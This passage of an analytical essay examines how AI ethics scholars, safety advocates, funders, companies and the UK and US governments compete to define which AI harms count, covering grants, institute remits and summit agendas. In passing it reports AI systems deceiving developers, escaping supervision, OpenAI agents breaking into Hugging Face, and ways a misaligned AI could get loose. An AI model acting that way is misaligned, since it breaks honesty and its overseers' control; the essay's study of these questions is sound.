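Häggström describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that caution will delay the benefits of AI. He has seen people propose all three possible alliances of two camps against the other. In the televised debate of June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom he counts as an accelerationist, argued on the same side as the AI ethics scholar Melanie Mitchell. Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists. Häggström himself wants ethics scholars and safety advocates to join forces against the accelerationists, since both groups think companies should be more careful.

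Bristow and colleagues worry that the two-camp story will become true because people who hear it often enough will pick a side and adopt the rest of that side's opinions. They ask researchers to say publicly when they agree with the other camp. This is good advice, but they underrate how useful the story is to the people who tell it. A group that claims authority over a problem needs some way to say who lacks that authority, and it can do this by pointing to a rival camp.

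*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, rather than over values. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests' arguments about AI companionship depended much more on values and definitions. But Koçak and colleagues sorted speakers by how hopeful they were, not by whether they studied ethics or safety. Many AI ethics scholars would say that their quarrel with existential-risk advocates is about whose suffering comes first, which a better forecast would not settle.

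## Money, training and access as sources of ownership

A group can gain authority over a problem without persuading its critics. Much of that authority comes from money, in a fairly ordinary way. A donor pays for a fellowship or an institute, and some of the people who pass through it become specialists who write reports and design tests. When an official, journalist or company later needs an expert, these specialists are available and have work to show, and they bring their definition of the problem with them.

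### From a grant to a call for advice

AI safety depended on donors more than most fields do, because much of it developed outside ordinary university departments. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a field with no established degree courses or credentials, whose funders had to choose whom to support without the usual evidence of ability. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and from 2016 the main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It paid for courses, fellowships, conferences and independent researchers, and supported both old and new institutes.

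The Coefficient Giving team responsible for recruitment gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named something the team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation.

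The survey can't show how many careers the money created. The team chose people who had entered the field or seemed about to, so it would have missed most of those who joined a reading group and then chose another career. Some respondents would probably have entered the field without any programme. But the answers do show who trained the newcomers, which is part of the evidence needed for a claim of ownership.

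Marius Hobbhahn's career, as Asya describes it, shows how a grant can lead someone to start testing for a danger. In 2015, during his first week at university, somebody gave him a copy of *Superintelligence*. In 2022 he took a grant to do safety research on the side, and in 2023 he joined MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He concluded that the biggest danger was a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do so.

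Companies may ask such organisations to investigate incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

The funder also helps decide what new organisations work on. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, explains that staff increasingly pick a gap themselves, find a founder and help the founder start. Their wish list included more outside auditors and a scorecard that rates AI companies. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, advertises unsolved problems that "no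 one owns". Here "owns" means being responsible for solving a problem, but whoever lists the unsolved problems already has some ownership in Gusfield's sense.

Donors have also paid for access to government more directly. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, and fellows whose salaries it funded went on to work in federal departments and congressional committees. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on Congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views of AI this crowds out.

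That last step is the hardest to prove. An office that accepts a fellow may want extra staff and ignore the fellow's opinions. After the release of ChatGPT, officials also needed people who understood language models, regardless of who had trained those people. Money also isn't the only way to gain access to policymakers. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics was unusually successful for a new field at getting policy attention, and that government strategy documents very commonly include long sections on it.

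### How the AI safety community built itself

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who gets friends, a career plan and a reading list from this community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

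Shazeda Ahmed began the work in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she says they started by looking at the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and saw it as another ordinary grant. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt and the Future Fund closed, but the community kept growing. It evidently didn't depend on Bankman-Fried alone, but it still had other donors, so its growth doesn't prove that it could do without money.

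Ahmed also says the community set up its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. The pollsters measure what share of the public thinks AI will kill everyone, and the figure then goes to journalists and policymakers. She thinks the community is using these institutions as they were designed to be used, not distorting them, and that this shows how easily any well-funded group could do the same.

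*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography. It credits the study with identifying sources of the community's influence, such as close networks and shared jargon, as well as the danger that everyone will think alike. Ethnography is well suited to studying how people come to share a view, but it doesn't measure their influence. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics scholars in depth. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the habits they describe are peculiar to AI safety or common to any young field with a cause.

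Ahmed criticises safety researchers for posting work on forums without peer review. Her own paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf, the other editor, said reviewers elsewhere had discouraged authors from naming power. Mutual review is stricter than none, but both groups felt shut out of established outlets and created their own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped the baggage of academia but may have lost some of its strengths.

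### What the funding totals count

Bristow and colleagues record AI ethics scholars' complaint that funding for existential risk draws money away from work on present harms. Some people on the safety side deny that there is any imbalance. Published totals don't resolve this disagreement because they count different things.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, has the widest list of funding for catastrophic-risk work. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it lists some money twice, when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives Coefficient Giving's total for every cause it supports. On the other side of the dispute, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition of ten foundations,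 including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network. *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million* (Cummings, 2026) reports on their shared fund.

| Funder | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $330 million | All its AI risk grants up to 2023 | Campos and Schiff |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | Public grants in 2025 from two of its funds; unpublished grants are extra | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
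| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Everything it directed in 2025, including causes unrelated to AI | Berger |
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion | A forecast of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation | *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Commitments by ten foundations over five years | MacArthur Foundation |
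| Humanity AI shared fund | Over $18 million | Money for joint grants, as of May 2026; $8 million already awarded | Cummings |

Dividing Humanity AI's $500 million by five doesn't give a figure comparable to a year of Coefficient Giving's grants, because Humanity AI isn't a fund for AI ethics in the way that Coefficient Giving's programme is a fund for catastrophic risk. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, members must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, protecting artists, work and personal security. A grant for AI in schools would count even if no AI ethics scholar took part. The foundations make some grants separately and others together, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. They announced a single total, without separate amounts for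 Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar. None of these figures include university salaries, which support many AI ethics scholars.

The coalition does fund the same means of gaining authority. According to Granted AI, a website for grant-seekers, the coalition's early grants included $2 million to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and $2 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Both produce the kind of reports officials and journalists read.

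Opponents of regulation treat the money as evidence of bad faith. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calculates that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. That funding may well explain why there are so many organisations, but not why the public would believe them. People also had their own reasons to distrust AI, including worries about their jobs.

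### Companies as possible owners

Much of the advocates' funding now comes from the AI industry, although Sacks presents their donors as its opponents. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of older donors, such as Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also depends on AI.

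An auditor whose future budget rises with the share price of the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Nobody has shown that any such auditor has been lenient, and a donor with a fortune in AI shares can still fund a harsh critic. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said it would immediately give away any equity it gains from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies, but this rule does not cover its donors' fortunes.

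Companies have other advantages that no foundation can match. They own the most capable models and decide who may examine them. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI asked it to. Companies also pay far more than universities. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that, by dominating the main machine learning conferences, company laboratories have shifted the whole field towards the companies' interests. De (2026) describes corporate talk of safety as a strategic discourse in which those with the most resources can steer public understanding and regulation.

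AI ethics scholars once had some of this access. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, and both lost that access along with their salaries. A researcher inside a company can see systems before the public does, argue with the engineers who build them and sometimes delay a release, while one outside has to work from published papers and whatever the company chooses to disclose. Gebru rebuilt her position by founding DAIR with money from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. This gave her independence but did not restore her access to Google's models.

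Twitter also cut most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team a few months later, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that companies punished people for raising algorithmic harms and now invest heavily in the safety camp's concerns, or at least profess support for them. But safety teams can be cut too. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superintelligent systems after both of the team's leaders resigned. In both fields, people whose authority depends on access through a company can lose it if the company withdraws that access.

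### Do warnings of extinction serve the industry?

The car makers who blamed drivers for crashes didn't want anyone to think of the car as dangerous. AI companies' chief executives, by contrast, have warned that their own product might end humanity. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that these warnings protect the companies better than denial would.

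Kayser-Bril begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead moved the discussion to a different danger. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, which would be expensive for the companies to fix. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the people who build such powerful systems could control them. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction, and in the same speech she praised voluntary rules that American companies had helped to write. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting. He thinks AI executives more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

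The account explains why companies might welcome the warnings, but it doesn't explain as well where the warnings came from. Kayser-Bril credits the statement that von der Leyen repeated to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they only signed it. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The idea is also much older than the companies' need for it. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had set out to speed up advanced AI, switched to working on its dangers in 2005, ten years before OpenAI existed. Any distraction was also incomplete, because the European Union still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules on systems that sort job applicants.

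Many existential-risk advocates are also the companies' opponents, so an industry looking for a harmless distraction is unlikely to have chosen them to provide it. Some want development to stop until somebody knows how to make it safe, and blame OpenAI and Anthropic most for speeding it up. Advocates still argue over a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI. Critics say it helped to start the race, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its approach to safety. Tallinn's own funding priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

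The companies' behaviour towards legislation is harder to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, and the governor vetoed it. Molly White found that a campaign group backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.3 million in a 2026 congressional primary in New York against Alex Bores, who had made regulating technology central to his campaign. A group backed by Anthropic spent about $3.5 million supporting him.

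Such resistance counts against the charge that companies talk about catastrophe to get rules that only they can afford to follow. But it fits Kayser-Bril's version of the charge quite well, since a company that wanted only to change the subject would praise voluntary commitments and fight binding ones. The resistance therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that the warnings aren't a strategy. Anthropic's support for Bores fits the distraction theory poorly, but it could suit a company that wanted costly rules for its rivals. Lobbying records alone aren't enough to tell whether anybody is sincere.

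Émile Torres, a critic of the AI companies, thinks many of their founders were sincere. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what the companies do, and that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were involved with ideas about superintelligence before they founded DeepMind. What founders said before they had a company to protect is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they say now, but it can't show that their beliefs have survived years of wealth and competition.

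Private records would help more. Lawsuits eventually exposed internal documents in which tobacco companies accepted findings that they disputed in public. The equivalent for AI would be emails in which an executive dismisses the extinction risk they warn about in speeches. If a company quietly held back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, that would suggest its warnings were sincere. The timing of warnings could also be evidence. If Kayser-Bril is right, executives should talk about extinction most when legislators are considering discrimination or copyright, and least when a binding bill on catastrophic risk is close to passing. A researcher could check this from public records by comparing the dates of speeches and bills.

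## How governments decided which AI harms to take on

Governments take on what Gusfield called political responsibility when they write a harm into a summit agenda, a public body's remit or an agreement with companies. Officials then have to spend time and money on that harm, and they have a reason to turn down work on anything the document omits. British and American officials have rewritten such documents several times since 2023. Almost all of them include attacks by people using AI, and some include loss of control. Bias appears less often in the later ones.

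### The agenda at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government published an introduction beforehand, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which defines AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. That definition would cover an unfair loan decision. But the introduction limits the summit to the risks of misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological attack, and of losing control over advanced systems.

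The officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation, but thought existing processes could deal with these best. They pointed to work at the OECD and the Council of Europe and to Britain's white paper on AI regulation. Leaving these harms to others was a sensible way to plan a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but existing processes can't fully explain the choice, because biological weapons and computer crime already had treaties and specialist agencies too. The officials also wanted to concentrate on harms most likely to come from the newest and most capable models, whereas much simpler systems can discriminate.

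Before the AI summit began, more than 100 organisations called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO. They wrote about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, unfair profiling by lenders, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predicting crime. They argued that dealing with such harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

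They also asked for a share in ownership of the problem. In the letter, they complained that companies were shaping the rules for their own products while the workers and communities most affected were excluded, and they demanded an equal say for those groups. One of the letter's three organisers was the Trades Union Congress, whose member unions represent 5.5 million British workers. This claim therefore comes closer than most in the dispute to people speaking for themselves, something Christensen says sociologists tend to miss.

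The signatories described the summit as preoccupied with remote dangers, and a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber placed those dangers hundreds of years away. This criticism does not fit the half of the agenda that dealt with misuse. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought that GPT-4 and similar systems already made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the government with defining the summit's scope precisely, but also says the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront.

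Participants at the summit discussed some of the harms that officials had set aside. A roundtable on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The roundtable on loss of control was more cautious, concluding that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. But Britain published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit, not as government policy, so they obliged nobody to act. In the chair's statement, Britain reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

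*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint text published by the UK government, lists bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention, and calls all of them critically important. The governments write of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only in the next paragraph, which is about the most capable models. They express special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. To address the risks from those models, the governments commit at the end to build scientific understanding, test models and hold more summits.

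Bias and privacy were therefore still outside the catastrophe category by the three signs of inclusion, even though governments had just called them critically important. Disinformation was a little closer because it appeared alongside the catastrophic risks, though as something AI might amplify.

### How Britain's institute stopped covering bias

In the same week, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test powerful models before and after their release. The institute had a wider remit than the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. This made bias part of the work of a body that could examine unreleased models, access that AI ethics scholars had mostly lost.

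Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its researchers would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. They would work with defence scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre and, through a new criminal misuse team, the Home Office.

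The official accounts make it hard to tell how much changed. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in the statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected the team's long-standing priorities. That contradicts what the government had promised in 2023, but it may accurately describe what the researchers had been doing. If so, they had done little work on bias in the fifteen months it was part of the institute's remit.

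In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition for technical and social solutions to discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" and could not tell whether ministers still had a plan for such harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The competition can help people build fairer software, but it doesn't let anyone test a leading company's model before release.

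The institute dropped bias from its domain and added fraud and child sexual abuse images at the same time. Neither addition threatens humanity, and both hurt people now, so a preference for future dangers over present ones can't explain Kyle's choice. Both are crimes that the Home Office and the police already deal with. Discrimination is also unlawful in Britain, but its victims mostly have to bring civil claims, and no security agency is responsible for it.

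### The American institute and its parent agency

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 grouped many kinds of harm under the heading of safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, found that it covered civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity. The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that using such a threshold means judging a model's danger by its size, which misses harms that depend on how people use it.

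President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two months later *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, had sent new instructions to the institute's research partners. The instructions no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the expected skills, and they added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

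The British and American governments both kept weapons and cyber-attacks among the AI harms they took on, but they treated bias differently. British ministers moved it to another programme. American officials kept the word but changed its meaning from systems that treat groups of people unfairly to systems with political leanings the administration disliked. A document can therefore mention bias but leave out nearly everything that AI ethics scholars mean by it.

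The American government also tried to change the subject of the international summits. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the previous summit, in Paris, to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, found that the New Delhi declaration put more emphasis on security and on voluntary, industry-led measures than the Bletchley declaration had.

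### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Both editions divide risks into the same three groups, but the sections within them differ.

| Group of risks | Sections in the 2025 edition | Sections in the 2026 edition |
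|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber-attacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyber-attacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

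The grouping assigns causal responsibility. It attributes malicious use to people with bad intentions, malfunctions to faults in a system, and systemic risks to the way a whole society adopts AI. In 2025 it classed bias as a malfunction, next to loss of control. That gave bias equal standing with the existential-risk advocates' main concern but made discrimination look like an engineering fault. Many AI ethics scholars would have put it among the systemic risks, since they trace it to inequalities that predate the software.

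The 2026 edition has no separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment or market concentration. Its scope was limited to emerging risks from the most capable models, much as officials had limited theirs at Bletchley. The report still covers some social harms. Manipulation remains under malicious use, and a new section on human autonomy covers people's growing reliance on AI.

Kyle's letter to Onwurah shows that a minister can use such a report selectively. He cited the 2025 edition as his reason for monitoring dangers from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. But the same edition had a section on bias, which he had just removed from the institute's remit.

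### Security officials and the fear of losing control

Existential-risk advocates at first gained rather little from these changes, even though dropping bias should in theory have left the institutes more time for their concerns. Kyle's announcement in Munich did not mention loss of control, which returned only in his letter and his statement to Parliament. Lutnick listed risks that security agencies had worried about long before language models.

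Wang's account of safety helps explain this. He calls it a boundary object, meaning an idea that different groups can work on together without agreeing on what it is. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, for example, are mostly about competition between the two countries, but anyone who fears an AI arms race can also count them as safety measures. Wang points out that growing tension with China might make a catastrophe more likely, a trade-off that is easy to miss when everybody calls the policy safety. A security ministry can thus use the advocates' language without sharing their view of what is most dangerous.

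Such ministries also buy AI systems. When Kyle announced the British institute's partnership with defence scientists, the AI Now Institute interpreted it as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that the systems' vulnerabilities could endanger national security. In May 2026 the American Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A department that both uses a technology and defines its dangers has more reason to consider what an enemy might do with it than what could go wrong in its own use.

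Secrecy strengthens this kind of ownership because advocates and AI ethics scholars have trouble disputing a definition they aren't allowed to read. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, with a confidential, voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked him to publish the framework.

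The British institute's leaders came from both intelligence and AI governance. In early 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Their job histories don't show which of them had more influence on the agenda, but they make it unlikely that either group had shut the other out.

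Later that year, loss of control became a central concern of British policy. In October, ministers said they would consider the risk while strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

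Burnham's description of the danger could have come from an existential-risk advocate, but the measures he proposes resemble those of a security regulator. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement that Britain wants during its 2027 G20 presidency: systems should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when they don't; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check on them; and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The list does not include the halt to development that many existential-risk advocates want. The £500 million that the Budget had provided for testing frontier AI was also to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

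So the advocates had won acceptance for their account of the danger, at least in Britain, but they did not fully own the problem. Elected ministers and security officials still decided what to do about it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Existential-risk advocates had used the term for a machine far more capable than any person. The administration's usage could cover a program that sorts job applications, but the accord doesn't necessarily address the harm such a program might do.

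The commitments are voluntary and describe kinds of oversight more than kinds of harm. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* identifies four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the arrangement binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

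Promising audits leaves open what the auditors should look for. They could check whether a model helps people make a virus, escapes supervision or rejects qualified women for jobs.

Unless officials specify which harms to test for, companies and their auditors will decide. Several of the organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models, including Apollo Research, grew out of the AI safety community. Hobbhahn founded Apollo to look for systems that deceive their developers. These organisations would probably test for the harms they know. An ordinary auditing firm might instead check only that a company had followed its own procedures.

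### Stories about the future and the agencies that already existed

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that the story of a coming catastrophe makes some futures look plausible enough for politicians to act on, draws attention away from others, and creates political "lock-in effects". Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the mechanism in their summary of an earlier study by Bareis and Christian Katzenbach comparing national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. A government that has invested in one picture of the future needs a return, and one that has made promises has to keep them, so changing course becomes harder.

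The British institute partly fits this. It survived a change of government, a new name and, in 2026, the abolition of the department it belonged to. Once ministers have hired over a hundred technical experts to study advanced models, they are likely to keep finding reasons to worry about those models. But the institute's list of harms changed during this time, so it has lasted longer than any one justification for it.

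Bareis and colleagues offer thinner evidence for the story's influence on governments. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, which can show what academics assume about AI but not what persuaded ministers. Their political examples, given as illustrations in the introduction, include von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's appointment to a group drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. They also say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vance, helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris and with Andreessen's own manifesto, which treats such worries as an obstacle to progress.

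Oldenburg and Papyshev systematically compare that manifesto with a problem statement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. They treat each text as a "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared picture of the future that institutions support and act on. They argue that all three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt a particular remedy. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute this is a global off-switch for dangerous AI development, for Andreessen it is free markets, and for DAIR it is organising by the communities that AI affects. A government that accepts any of these pictures will see little point in many ordinary policies.

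They then find similar assumptions in several governments' policies, but admit they don't know whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the press or some other route. One text per group is also a small sample, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more pessimistic than many existential-risk advocates. Officials could also have written similar policies without reading any of the three texts.

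A rival explanation is that officials chose harms that suited the agencies they already had. The British documents give this a good deal of support. Defence scientists could help with biological and chemical weapons, the National Cyber Security Centre with computer attacks, and the Home Office with fraud and child abuse. When the government abolished the technology department in July 2026, it moved AI policy and work with the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). "Information resilience" went to the department for culture and digital matters (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026). In a speech that October, the AI minister, Narayan, described working with another department on what he called social harms, such as fake intimate images and risks to children,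 before turning to the institute's work on powerful systems (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

Oldenburg and Papyshev use their foreign examples to make a different point, but the examples also support the rival explanation. They describe Chinese policy as part of national development planning, Russian policy as an effort to avoid depending on Western technology, and Brazilian policy as a way to raise productivity. Each government seems to have fitted AI into a programme it was already running.

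However, the existence of a suitable agency can't by itself explain why governments took on a harm, because officials at Bletchley cited existing processes as their reason for leaving bias out. A narrower explanation works better. Ministers were building institutions for national security, and they included harms that security agencies knew how to handle, which left out discrimination even though it had regulators and courts.

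Loss of control doesn't fit even the narrower version very well. In 2023 no ministry had experience of machines that evade human oversight, and the participants at Bletchley agreed that existing models could not do so on a dangerous scale. The risk seems unlikely to have reached the agenda without people who had spent years arguing that it would matter. By October 2026 ministers were looking for a way to include it in a cybersecurity bill, where officials could treat it much like other threats to hospitals and power stations.

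## How misuse became a catastrophic risk

Almost every official list of AI dangers since 2023 has included attacks by people using AI, yet the original argument about extinction did not need an attacker. The paperclip machine is dangerous because of the goal it pursues, and would be just as dangerous if its owner meant well. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers, companies and legislators added deliberate harm to the category of catastrophic risks, though they accepted some kinds much more readily than others.

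### From the machine's goals to the user's

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out the ways in which AI could cause human extinction. They were concerned with what they called "prepotent" AI, roughly a system that would transform the world and that people could not stop. If such a system was also misaligned, people might not survive what it did. They described five ways it could get loose:

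- No single team is responsible for building it.
- Its developers don't realise how powerful it is.
- Its developers don't realise that it is misaligned.
- It gets out against its developers' wishes.
- Its developers release it on purpose.

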